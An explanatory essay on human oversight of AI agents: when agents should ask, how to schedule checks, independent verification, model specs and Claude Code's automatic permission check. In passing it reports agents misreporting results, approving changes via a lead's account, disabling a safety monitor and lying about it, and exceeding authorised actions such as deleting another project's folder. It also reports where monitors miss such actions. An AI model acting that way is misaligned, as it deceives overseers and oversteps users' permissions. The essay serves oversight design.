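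The agent may make a change on its own if it affects only how the work gets done and doesn't change the result, the commitments or the data involved. It may also make a change that affects the result, but must report it, if the change fits what the person who accepted the plan evidently wanted and she can still reverse it when she reads about it. It needs new approval if the change breaks a requirement or commitment, reaches data or systems outside the plan, adds something irreversible, or would probably have made her reject the plan.

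For the customer records, the rule works out like this:

| Change the agent wants to make | What it should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table in batches because one large query fails | Go ahead | The result is the same |
| Ignore capital letters, so that "anna berg" matches "Anna Berg" | Report it before deleting anything | It fits her intention, and she can check the matches |
| Leave records without a name unmerged | Report it | Some duplicates remain, but she loses no data |
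| Treat "A. Berg" as "Anna Berg" | Ask for new approval | The other customer may be Anders Berg, who shares her mailbox |
| Match records without a name on the email address alone | Ask for new approval | It breaks the rule she added |
| Keep the record with the latest order because the update dates are wrong | Ask for new approval | It changes which data survive |

Unless the analyst has a backup, the agent must tell her about any choice that affects a deletion before the deletion happens. If it mentions the capital letters in its final message, after it has deleted the duplicates, she can no longer do anything about a bad match.

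This rule relies on the agent to notice the problem, and an agent that doesn't realise that "A. Berg" could be two people will not ask. The analyst can reduce this risk by putting conditions in the plan that ordinary software can test. For example, the merge could stop if any group contains two different first names or initials. "A. Berg" and "Anna Berg" would then stop the merge whether or not the agent saw a problem. Such conditions also produce fewer needless questions than an instruction to ask about anything unexpected. That instruction could lead to so many prompts that people go back to approving them carelessly.

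### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used the plan as a stand-in for the finished work. But how good a plan looks is a poor guide to whether the work succeeded. Oota and colleagues had an AI model rate the plans for the household tasks, and the ratings' correlation with success was at most 0.18, so they accounted for at most about 3% of the variation. Most of the plans got fairly high ratings, which leaves less room for a correlation, but a reviewer who sees only polished plans also has little difference in quality to go on.

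A reviewer can rely on tests instead of the agent's own report if the tests cover what the person asked for and the agent cannot weaken them unnoticed. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as their tasks required, and removed 101 lines that checked results. None of these removals hid a failure of the original tests, but a reviewer can only know this by running the original tests again. The reviewer should also check what each test actually exercised. In one case described by Sun and colleagues, an agent reported that its connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

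Comparing the files before and after a run shows changes that the agent did not mention, including changes outside the agreed scope. It doesn't show what the agent read or sent, so the reviewer also needs a log that software records and the agent cannot edit. Records of approval need the same protection from the agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this requirement, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

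Few people will read a whole log, but software can compare it with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of real reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same AI model only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A team that wants an AI check should therefore tell the model what to look for.

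In Felder and colleagues' study, agents kept nearly all the commitments in their Waypoint plans. The researchers recommend a completion record that, for each commitment, gives evidence that the agent carried it out or shows where it did not. The record keeps the agent's own account separate from any independent check and lists what the agent left out or did not verify.

The analyst can check her six steps without a detector. Before the agent deletes anything, she or a colleague can run three short database queries: the total of unpaid invoices before and after the merge, the number of records due for deletion, and a list of merged groups in which the names differ. The list would include "A. Berg" and "Anna Berg", whatever the agent wrote in its report.

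## When should the agent stop and ask?

An agent should stop and ask when the expected harm of acting on a wrong guess is greater than the harm of interrupting someone. Horvitz set out this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, an assistant that offered to add meetings mentioned in email to people's calendars. His calculation deals with one decision at a time. In a plan with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so when and how often a person checks the work also matters.

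### Acting, asking or doing nothing

For each email a user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a program trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz gives each outcome a value between zero and one. The values in this table are only examples.

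| | She wants an appointment | She does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| **Fill it in** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Ask first** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, the expected values are:

fill it in = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.0

ask first = p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.8

do nothing = p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 1.0

LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected utility. With these values, it should do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and about 89%, and fill in the appointment when p is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should fill in the appointment whenever p was above about 59%, and about two in five of the appointments it filled in near that threshold would be unwanted.

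The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needs to be more certain before it acts. If she is in a hurry, she loses more by getting no help, and LookOut can act with less certainty. Users could change the underlying values or set the two thresholds directly.

An agent carrying out an accepted plan mostly chooses between acting and asking, because doing nothing leaves the task unfinished. Horvitz's reasoning then reduces to a short rule:

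ask if (1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the loss from interrupting the person. The rule assumes that the person knows the answer.

Suppose the agent merging the mail-order firm's customer records is 95% sure that "A. Berg" is Anna Berg. A wrong merge would take the analyst two hours to repair, and answering a question would take her a minute. Guessing would take six minutes of her time on average, so the agent should ask. If it is 99.9% sure that "anna berg" is Anna Berg, guessing would take about seven seconds of her time on average, so it should merge the records without asking. Given these repair and answering times, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 99.2% sure.

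A minute is probably too low a value for c, the burden of asking a question, because each extra question also makes the analyst a little less likely to read the next one carefully. An agent with 40 doubtful names should therefore put them in one list instead of asking 40 times.

Estimating p is a harder problem. LookOut only had to recognise one thing a user might want, and it could learn from what users did after reading similar messages. An agent that has just invented a rule for matching initials has no such record. If it is overconfident, it will ask too rarely, and the formula will leave out any possibility the agent has overlooked.

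LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The merging agent could likewise merge only the groups in which full names and email addresses match. This is often better than guessing or asking, because most of the work gets done and the analyst can deal with the doubtful groups when it suits her.

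Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. People took longer to turn to their calendar after opening a long message than a short one, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the message was long. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Taking no action without an answer is a good default for agents too. For example, if nobody answers a question about deleting records, the agent should keep them.

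### Why a chain of steps changes the problem

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time. It may not be especially uncertain about any of them, so a rule to ask when uncertain may not catch the error. A person who checks the work at intervals can catch errors the agent doesn't suspect, but the longer she waits between checks, the more work the agent may have built on a mistake.

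Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing an image and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. For most of the tasks, people saw the work only when the agent had finished. They usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with what they had asked for.
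2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history, then went through it from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one hotel booking, the list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9, and everything the agent did next depended on the wrong date.

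Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But one participant said that if he had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

### How the calculation works

The calculation starts from the last step the person has confirmed and asks how long the rest of the task will take if the next check comes at a given point. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

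T[i, j] = c + P × V[j] + Σ Fₘ × (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V[m − 1])

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The symbols mean:

- **i** is the last step that the person has confirmed as right, or 0 at the start, and **j** is the step after which the agent next stops for a check.
- **T[i, j]** is the expected time from i to the end of the task.
- **c** is the time it takes to confirm, which means looking at the result after step j and deciding whether it is right.
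- **P** is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right. It is the product of the steps' individual reliabilities.
- **V[j]** is the expected time from j to the end if all later checks come at the best points. It is the smallest of the values T[j, k] for the possible next checks k.
- **Fₘ** is the probability that m is the first wrong step, so every step between i and m is right and m is wrong.
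- **Dₘ** is the time it takes to diagnose the error by inspecting the steps one at a time from i + 1 to m.
- **Kₘ** is the time it takes to tell the agent what to correct.
- **Rₘ** is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- **V[m − 1]** is the expected time to the end from the last step that was right.

The person always spends time c. If everything so far is right, she continues from j. Otherwise she also spends time diagnosing the error, correcting it and redoing work, and the task resumes from the step before the error. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time on any schedule.

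Each value depends on values later in the task, so the software works backwards. There is always a check after the last step. From the second-to-last step, this final check is the only possible next one, so the expected time is easy to compute. The software then moves back a step, compares the possible next checks using the values it already has, and stores the best one. When it reaches the start, it has a complete schedule.

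A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, each step is right 85% of the time, and confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Correction time does not affect which schedule is best, because someone has to correct every error under any schedule, so the example omits it.

If the person has already confirmed step 1, she pays one unit to check step 2. With a probability of 15%, she also pays one unit to diagnose it and one to redo it, and is then back where she started:

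V[1] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[1]), so V[1] = 1.53

If she checks after each step, the first step adds the same kind of cost:

T[0, 1] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T[0, 1]), so T[0, 1] = 3.06

If she checks only at the end, the first error can be in step 1 (15%) or step 2 (0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%). In step 1, it costs one unit to diagnose and two to redo. In step 2, it costs two to diagnose and one to redo:

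T[0, 2] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T[0, 2]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so T[0, 2] = 2.39

One check at the end therefore takes less time. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability and for an agent that is slow to redo its work.

| Reliability of each step | Cost of redoing a step | One check at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.42 | 2.32 |
| 85% | 1 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
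| 50% | 1 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 85% | 10 | 7.15 | 6.24 |

At 50% reliability, checking after each step becomes the better choice, because the agent so often builds step 2 on a faulty step 1. With all costs equal to one, the two schedules break even at a reliability of about 62%. At 85%, checking after each step becomes the better choice if redoing a step costs ten units instead of one.

In the formula, a step is as likely to fail after a correction as before it, even though the person has just explained what was wrong. If corrections always worked, every total in the table would be smaller, but the schedule with the lower total in each row would not change.

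For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule of checks at reliabilities from 60% to 99%. Up to about 70%, the schedule has a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains. About 15% of runs still contain an error at that reliability, but when repair is quick, fixing occasional errors at the end takes less time than looking for them throughout every run.

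The best schedule puts more checks where the agent is likely to fail. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle of a task a reliability of 75% and the others 90% or 95%. The checks clustered around those four steps. Checks should also be further apart if each one takes longer, and closer together if redoing work is slow.

### Forty-eight people and a simulated agent

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). For each kind, participants did one task with intermediate checks placed by the formula and a similar one with a single check at the end. The agent made an error in each of these tasks. Participants also did one task without an error, so that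 they would not always expect one.

Participants took an average of 265 seconds with one check at the end and 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the intermediate checks disrupted their work.

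Intermediate checks helped almost only when the agent went wrong early, where they cut the task time by about 29%. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late errors. A team that can add only one extra check should therefore probably put it early. In the plan for merging customer records, a natural place is after step 2, when the agent has grouped the supposed duplicates but changed nothing.

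The saving would be smaller for a more reliable agent. Nearly every task in the study contained an error, and when there is none, an intermediate check only takes up time. If a check wastes about as much time in an error-free task as it did in tasks with a late error, a rough estimate is that this schedule saves time overall only when at least a quarter of tasks contain an error. But the formula would schedule fewer checks as the agent improved, which would reduce the waste.

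At the reliabilities in the study, between 87.5% and 93% per step, the agent would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. Zhou and colleagues based these figures on their own trials and on published tests of models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Current agents are far more reliable on short tasks like these, so the trade-off matters more for their longer tasks, where many steps can still add up to a substantial chance of error.

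Most of the time saved was waiting time. Participants spent 78% of the session waiting for the agent to work, 13% confirming results and 9% diagnosing errors. Less waiting helps someone who sits and watches, but a programmer who does other work in the meantime loses little when the agent repeats a few steps. For her, the main burden is having to stop what she is doing and remember what the agent was working on. Intermediate checks interrupt her more often, and the study, in which participants had nothing else to do, did not measure how much interruptions disrupt people's work.

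In tests with people, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with only one alternative, a single check at the end. They used simulations to compare it with schedules that placed checks at random points. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Choosing a sensible number of checks therefore seems to matter more for speed than placing them at exact points.

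Participants did not always judge well when to check. Many thought the shopping cart task was trivial and expected to need few checks, but the agent often failed at it. People are likely to make the same mistake with office work that is easy for a person, such as copying figures from one table to another.

### When the reviewer misses the error

The calculation assumes that there is a clear difference between right and wrong, and that the person sees it whenever she looks. Even the first eight participants failed to identify an error in five of their 40 runs. Two of the five were hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake, because it sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections. In the other three, all in Overcooked, people saw that something had gone wrong but did not find the first mistake, partly because the agent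 kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

Judging a schedule of checks on time alone makes careless review look efficient. Suppose the reviewer in the two-step example notices only half of the errors. With one check at the end and a reliability of 85%, the expected time falls from 2.39 units to 1.62, because nobody spends time repairing the unnoticed errors, but the finished work is wrong in about 16% of cases. A reviewer who approves everything unread would need only one unit, and the work would be wrong in 28% of cases.

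A check after each step may reduce the damage, because the reviewer gets a second chance at the end to find an error in step 1. If her two looks are independent, the share of wrong results falls from about 16% to 12%. But if she overlooks the same errors both times, it stays at 16% and the extra check only takes up her time. The second case is more realistic when the error is a false assumption. An analyst who doesn't know that married couples share mailboxes will approve the groups after step 2 and again after step 6.

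An intermediate check can make an error harder to find. Once a person confirms a step, the calculation counts all earlier steps as correct, so she looks for errors only in later ones. This saves time if she was right, but if she missed an error, she will search the wrong part of the record because she trusts her own approval.

Missed errors also distort the reliability estimates that determine how often the agent stops. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from published test results and updating the estimate with the agent's successes and failures. For example, the software might start with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, an estimate of 90%. If the user then approves 40 steps in a row, the estimate rises to 49 out of 50, or 98%, and the agent stops less often. If four of those steps were in fact wrong, the estimate should have stayed at 90%. The software would thus ask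 a user less often after she stopped reading the steps and simply approved them. To avoid this, the software should count a step as a success only when there is other evidence, such as a test or the user's response to planted errors, which airports use with baggage screeners.

### When nobody can redo the step

The agent could correct every error in the study by repeating its work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can also cost money, embarrass someone or destroy data. They suggest adding these harms to the formula, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

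Even moderate harm changes the best schedule for checks. Suppose step 1 groups duplicate records and step 2 deletes all but one in each group. At 85% reliability, a check between the two steps adds 0.67 units to the expected time, but it prevents a wrong deletion in the 15% of cases where the grouping is wrong. The check is worth having if a wrong deletion does harm equivalent to more than about 4.5 units of time (0.67 divided by 0.15), or 45 seconds if one unit is ten seconds.

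The same calculation for more reliable agents gives higher thresholds, but they are still low compared with the loss of customer records:

| Reliability of each step | Time a check before the deletion adds | Harm at which the check is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 95% | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 10 seconds | 16 minutes |

These thresholds apply to a reviewer who recognises every wrong grouping. If she recognises only half, the harm has to be more than twice as large to justify the check. That makes less difference for customer records, which could take days to reconstruct, if anyone can reconstruct them at all, than for a file the agent could regenerate in a few minutes.

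Such a check has to come before the irreversible step. Evenly spaced checks can easily fall just after a deletion, when the analyst can only find out what she has lost. She should also see the groups themselves. If the agent only asks whether it may proceed to step 5, she is no more likely to notice the married couple than when she first read the plan.

The agent can instead make the step reversible by copying the customer table first. If the merge is wrong, the analyst loses only the time it takes to restore the copy, provided she discovers the error before people start changing the merged records. This makes the expected loss much lower, so by Horvitz's rule the agent can ask fewer questions. An email to every customer cannot be undone, so the agent should stop and ask before sending it, even if it is almost certain that the text is right.

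### What developers tell their models to do

For most agents, whether they stop and ask depends largely on their training and instructions, not on a calculated threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

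These two instructions correspond to the two parts of Horvitz's rule, the chance of being wrong and the resulting loss. The Spec puts no numbers on either, so the model has to judge what is "appropriate". OpenAI also doesn't want the model to ask about everything. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, a model working as an agent should fill in details that the user left out, while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. The merging agent should therefore decide for itself how many rows to read at a time, but it should ask whether a couple counts as one customer if the answer determines which records it deletes.

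OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Expecting a model to look beyond the literal request could lead it to guess more, which the new text is meant to prevent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and quotes a passage on this point. Under that passage, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has made.

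By his account, the model should check with the user when it expects that she might not stand by her request on reflection, or when an opportunity comes up that she might want. If a request is unclear, it should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to another agent.

The instruction to control and communicate side effects used to be at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override. It is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to an AI model he consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. At a minimum, people should be careful with blanket instructions. An analyst who types "don't bother me with questions, just finish" is probably thinking of trivial questions, but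 the agent could apply the instruction to questions about deletions too.

The second change is a new root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that mistook the live customer table for test data might see no reason to ask before deleting from it, because it would have set the loss L in Horvitz's rule to zero based on a guess.

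Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This matters for clarifying questions because obvious cases need the least guidance. Almost anyone would expect an agent to ask before emptying a desktop, but it is much less clear whether the agent should interrupt a meeting to ask about one of 6,700 duplicate records.

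Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Rules are easier for a reviewer to check against the agent's trace. She can see whether the agent stopped before a deletion, but it is harder to judge whether the agent showed good character when it decided it didn't need to ask.

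Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The 2025 edition contained the same admission. A week before the revision, according to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and falsely denied it. The analyst should therefore not rely on the agent to recognise when to ask. She can add the most important stop to the plan herself, between steps 4 and 5, and set the database to block any deletion until she has approved the list of groups.

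## Which decisions should stay with a person?

Anthropic and its critics agree that people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic lets software decide on most individual actions, which has been the default in Claude Code since August 2026. The critics would redesign agents around the people who oversee them. The two sides are closer than they seem, because a permission prompt requires the user to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether they want it. Software is getting good at judging danger but often lacks the information to tell what the user wants.

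### What the automatic check decides

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code goes through a fixed sequence when the agent wants to act. The user's own rules, such as a ban on a certain command, generally come first. With a few exceptions, the agent can then read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, since a programmer can inspect and reverse the edits. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including most terminal commands, before they run.

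This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the model to a bad decision. The model blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing live systems, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. An action does not pass merely because it serves the user's goal. For example, a user who writes "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) has not authorised the agent to delete them in bulk.

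When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user can approve the action herself, but to approve a deletion she has to name what the agent may delete rather than give general permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the check pauses and she gets permission prompts again.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

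In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when users still had to switch on the check themselves. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

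Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the check. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least seven out of ten, where seven is as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

Users chose their own mode, so the gap between the modes is hard to interpret. Programmers who work on live databases may prefer to approve actions by hand. Their sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval protected them just as well. Manual approval could also look safer than it is if the most careful people kept using it.

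Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without an approval prompt, because Claude Code suspends users' broadest standing permissions only while the check is on.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged sessions under the check about 2.6 times as often, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be the same in both modes. That could happen if the systems also flag dangerous attempts that the check then stops.

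The comparison and the experiment in which 1,053 testers mostly approved a planted dangerous command still suggest that the check protects a typical user better than prompts she hardly reads. They provide much less evidence about a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

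Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour the check, because agents that rarely stop can do more work. Among its business customers, users of the check submit about 25% more pull requests, though they chose to use it and may differ in other ways.

### The case for rebuilding oversight around the overseer

Tired reviewers are a low standard to compare an agent against if the agent's design tired them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that, because of how companies build and deploy agents, overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

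Their argument begins with the user, who has to supervise the agent while trying to get her own work done. To supervise it properly, she would have to follow its plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, which appear faster than she can read them. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept her own knowledge fresh, so she becomes less able to recognise its mistakes.

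Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train their agents on it, they will also be training them on careless approvals. The agents may then learn to write confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even more careless.

Psychologists knew about the loss of skill long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants whose designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. The operators still had to take over when something went wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, but they were getting less practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

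The same could happen at the mail-order firm. The analyst has merged customer records herself, so she may remember couples who share a mailbox. Someone hired next year only to approve an agent's merges may never have come across such a couple.

However, this is not a strong argument for keeping permission prompts. Approving a hundred harmless terminal commands teaches the analyst nothing about customers, so she loses little skill when the prompts disappear. She needs to practise merging records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, she could merge a small sample by hand every few months and compare her result with the agent's.

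Green, who studies technology policy, raises a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can therefore do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an unreliable tool by saying that an official has the final say, then blame that official when the tool fails.

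Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before anyone relies on it. The same criticism applies to a company that buys an unreliable agent and adds an "approve" button. It also applies to the reforms Mitchell and colleagues propose, because better training for reviewers could make it easier to keep an agent that nobody should be using.

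Most of those reforms give the reviewer fewer decisions and better conditions for making them. She would write down her own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. Her employer would not judge her by how much she approves, and she would not personally benefit from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues also want clear limits on what an agent may do alone and automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgement, but they do not ask for a person to approve every command.

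Many experiments support the paper's claim that people check machines poorly, but the evidence that using AI causes lasting loss of skill is more preliminary. It includes users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper does not test its remedies on people who supervise agents. The remedies also take working time, and companies that adopted agents to save labour may be reluctant to give it up.

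Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person is expected to authorise what it does.

### Dangerous actions and unwanted ones

In April 2026, most agents still relied on people to limit what they did. Of the 21 agent products that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 15 asked for approval during a run, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 accepted written rules. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human involvement is indispensable. But companies' practices are weak evidence for that, as Claude Code's change of default four months later shows.

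Their better argument is that a decision can depend on something only the user knows, such as whether a married couple should count as one customer. A more capable model might identify the question sooner, but someone at the firm would still have to answer it.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) shows that an action can seem safe without being authorised. The researchers collected 50 real work sessions from six developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had authorised. When they replayed the sessions through Claude Code's automatic check, it approved 285 of the 291. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and the check treated this as an ordinary operation on local files.

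Anthropic designed the check to catch actions that are risky in themselves, and many of the 291 may have been harmless, so the result does not mean that it missed 285 accidents. Its current rules also cover the permanent destruction of files that existed before a session, so it might now block the deletion of that folder. But a user who relies on the check to keep the agent within her intentions is using it for something it was not mainly designed to do.

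With the check in place, the agent may even ask her fewer questions about what she wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's automatic mode encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's request explicitly relies on them, so the analyst should write "show me the groups before you delete anything" in her request. The check treats this instruction as a reason to block the deletion, but it can lose the instruction if the software condenses a long conversation. To guarantee the block, she needs a fixed rule that forbids deletion.

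### Between asking every time and never asking

Standing rules let a user decide in advance, but most people in Yan's experiment postponed the decision by choosing "ask". They then blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who decided on all 18 actions one by one.

In another group in that experiment, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 and 67% of those that came up for approval in the group with rules. Participants who reviewed only the actions the model sent back therefore decided no better than those who reviewed every action.

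Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group with the filter, 84% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. But some people passed up an easy protection. A "never" rule would have blocked both actions that read private information without getting in the way of the task, because neither action was requested. Only ten of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "never", and 23 chose "ask".

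Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the user's decision to a moment when she may well say yes, so it is not a neutral compromise. Screens for setting rules could show examples of the prompts that "ask" will produce. Yan later added some people to the group with rules without randomising them, but that group did no better when the analysis left them out.

Narrower permissions may make people more willing to decide in advance. Li and colleagues built a tool for this, ConLeash. When an agent is about to email a brochure, an ordinary prompt may offer only "allow once" or "always allow" for the whole email tool. ConLeash also offers permission for particular files and recipients. It then allows similar emails, and prompts the user again if the agent tries to attach a different file or write to someone else.

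In a trial, 16 people gave a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 42% of actions through under permissions people had already given, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in plain language, and the software correctly enforced 45 of them. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

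The trial mainly measured which permissions people chose and what they preferred, so it doesn't show whether they stopped more unwanted actions. In the replay of the 50 sessions, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that exceeded the user's permission. However, Li and colleagues labelled those actions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which gives it an advantage over Claude Code's check. ConLeash also uses a language model to work out what each action does, and the model can get this wrong.

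A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach, regardless of what anyone approves. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced two features built on sandboxes for Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one that lets the agent write only in its working folder and gives it no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

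Sandboxes are especially useful for people who can't judge whether an agent's action is safe. Anthropic points out that an office worker should not have to decide whether a complicated terminal command is safe. Cowork, its agent for office work, therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user can also let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them. A sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes in the files the agent is allowed to change, so an agent with permission to edit a folder of contracts can still put the wrong date in every one.

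Undo lets a person decide after an action instead of before it, but it works best if someone notices the mistake quickly. If the analyst restores her copy of the customer table a week after a bad merge, the firm will have to re-enter the orders from that week. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them, but did not test it.

How well staged execution, which the scientists used in Cocoa, works depends on what the first stage contains. The agent could merge 100 groups on a copy and wait for the analyst to inspect them. But the first 100 groups may not contain a couple who share a mailbox, so the agent should include groups in which the first names differ.

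Reviewing actions in groups can also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work, then present all the changes together. If "A. Berg" and "Anna Berg" appear in a list of 40 doubtful matches, the analyst can see that initials are a general problem and correct the rule once. But nobody will read a list of 6,700 merged records, so the software has to put the unusual ones at the top.

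### Dividing the decisions

These findings suggest a division of labour based on whether the firm can reverse an action and how much harm a mistake would do. Nobody has tested it as a whole. For the mail-order firm, it might look like this:

| Can the firm undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Who or what decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Small | The agent, inside a sandbox | Edit the script that merges records |
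| Yes | Large | The agent works on a copy, and a person decides whether to use the result | Merge the customer table |
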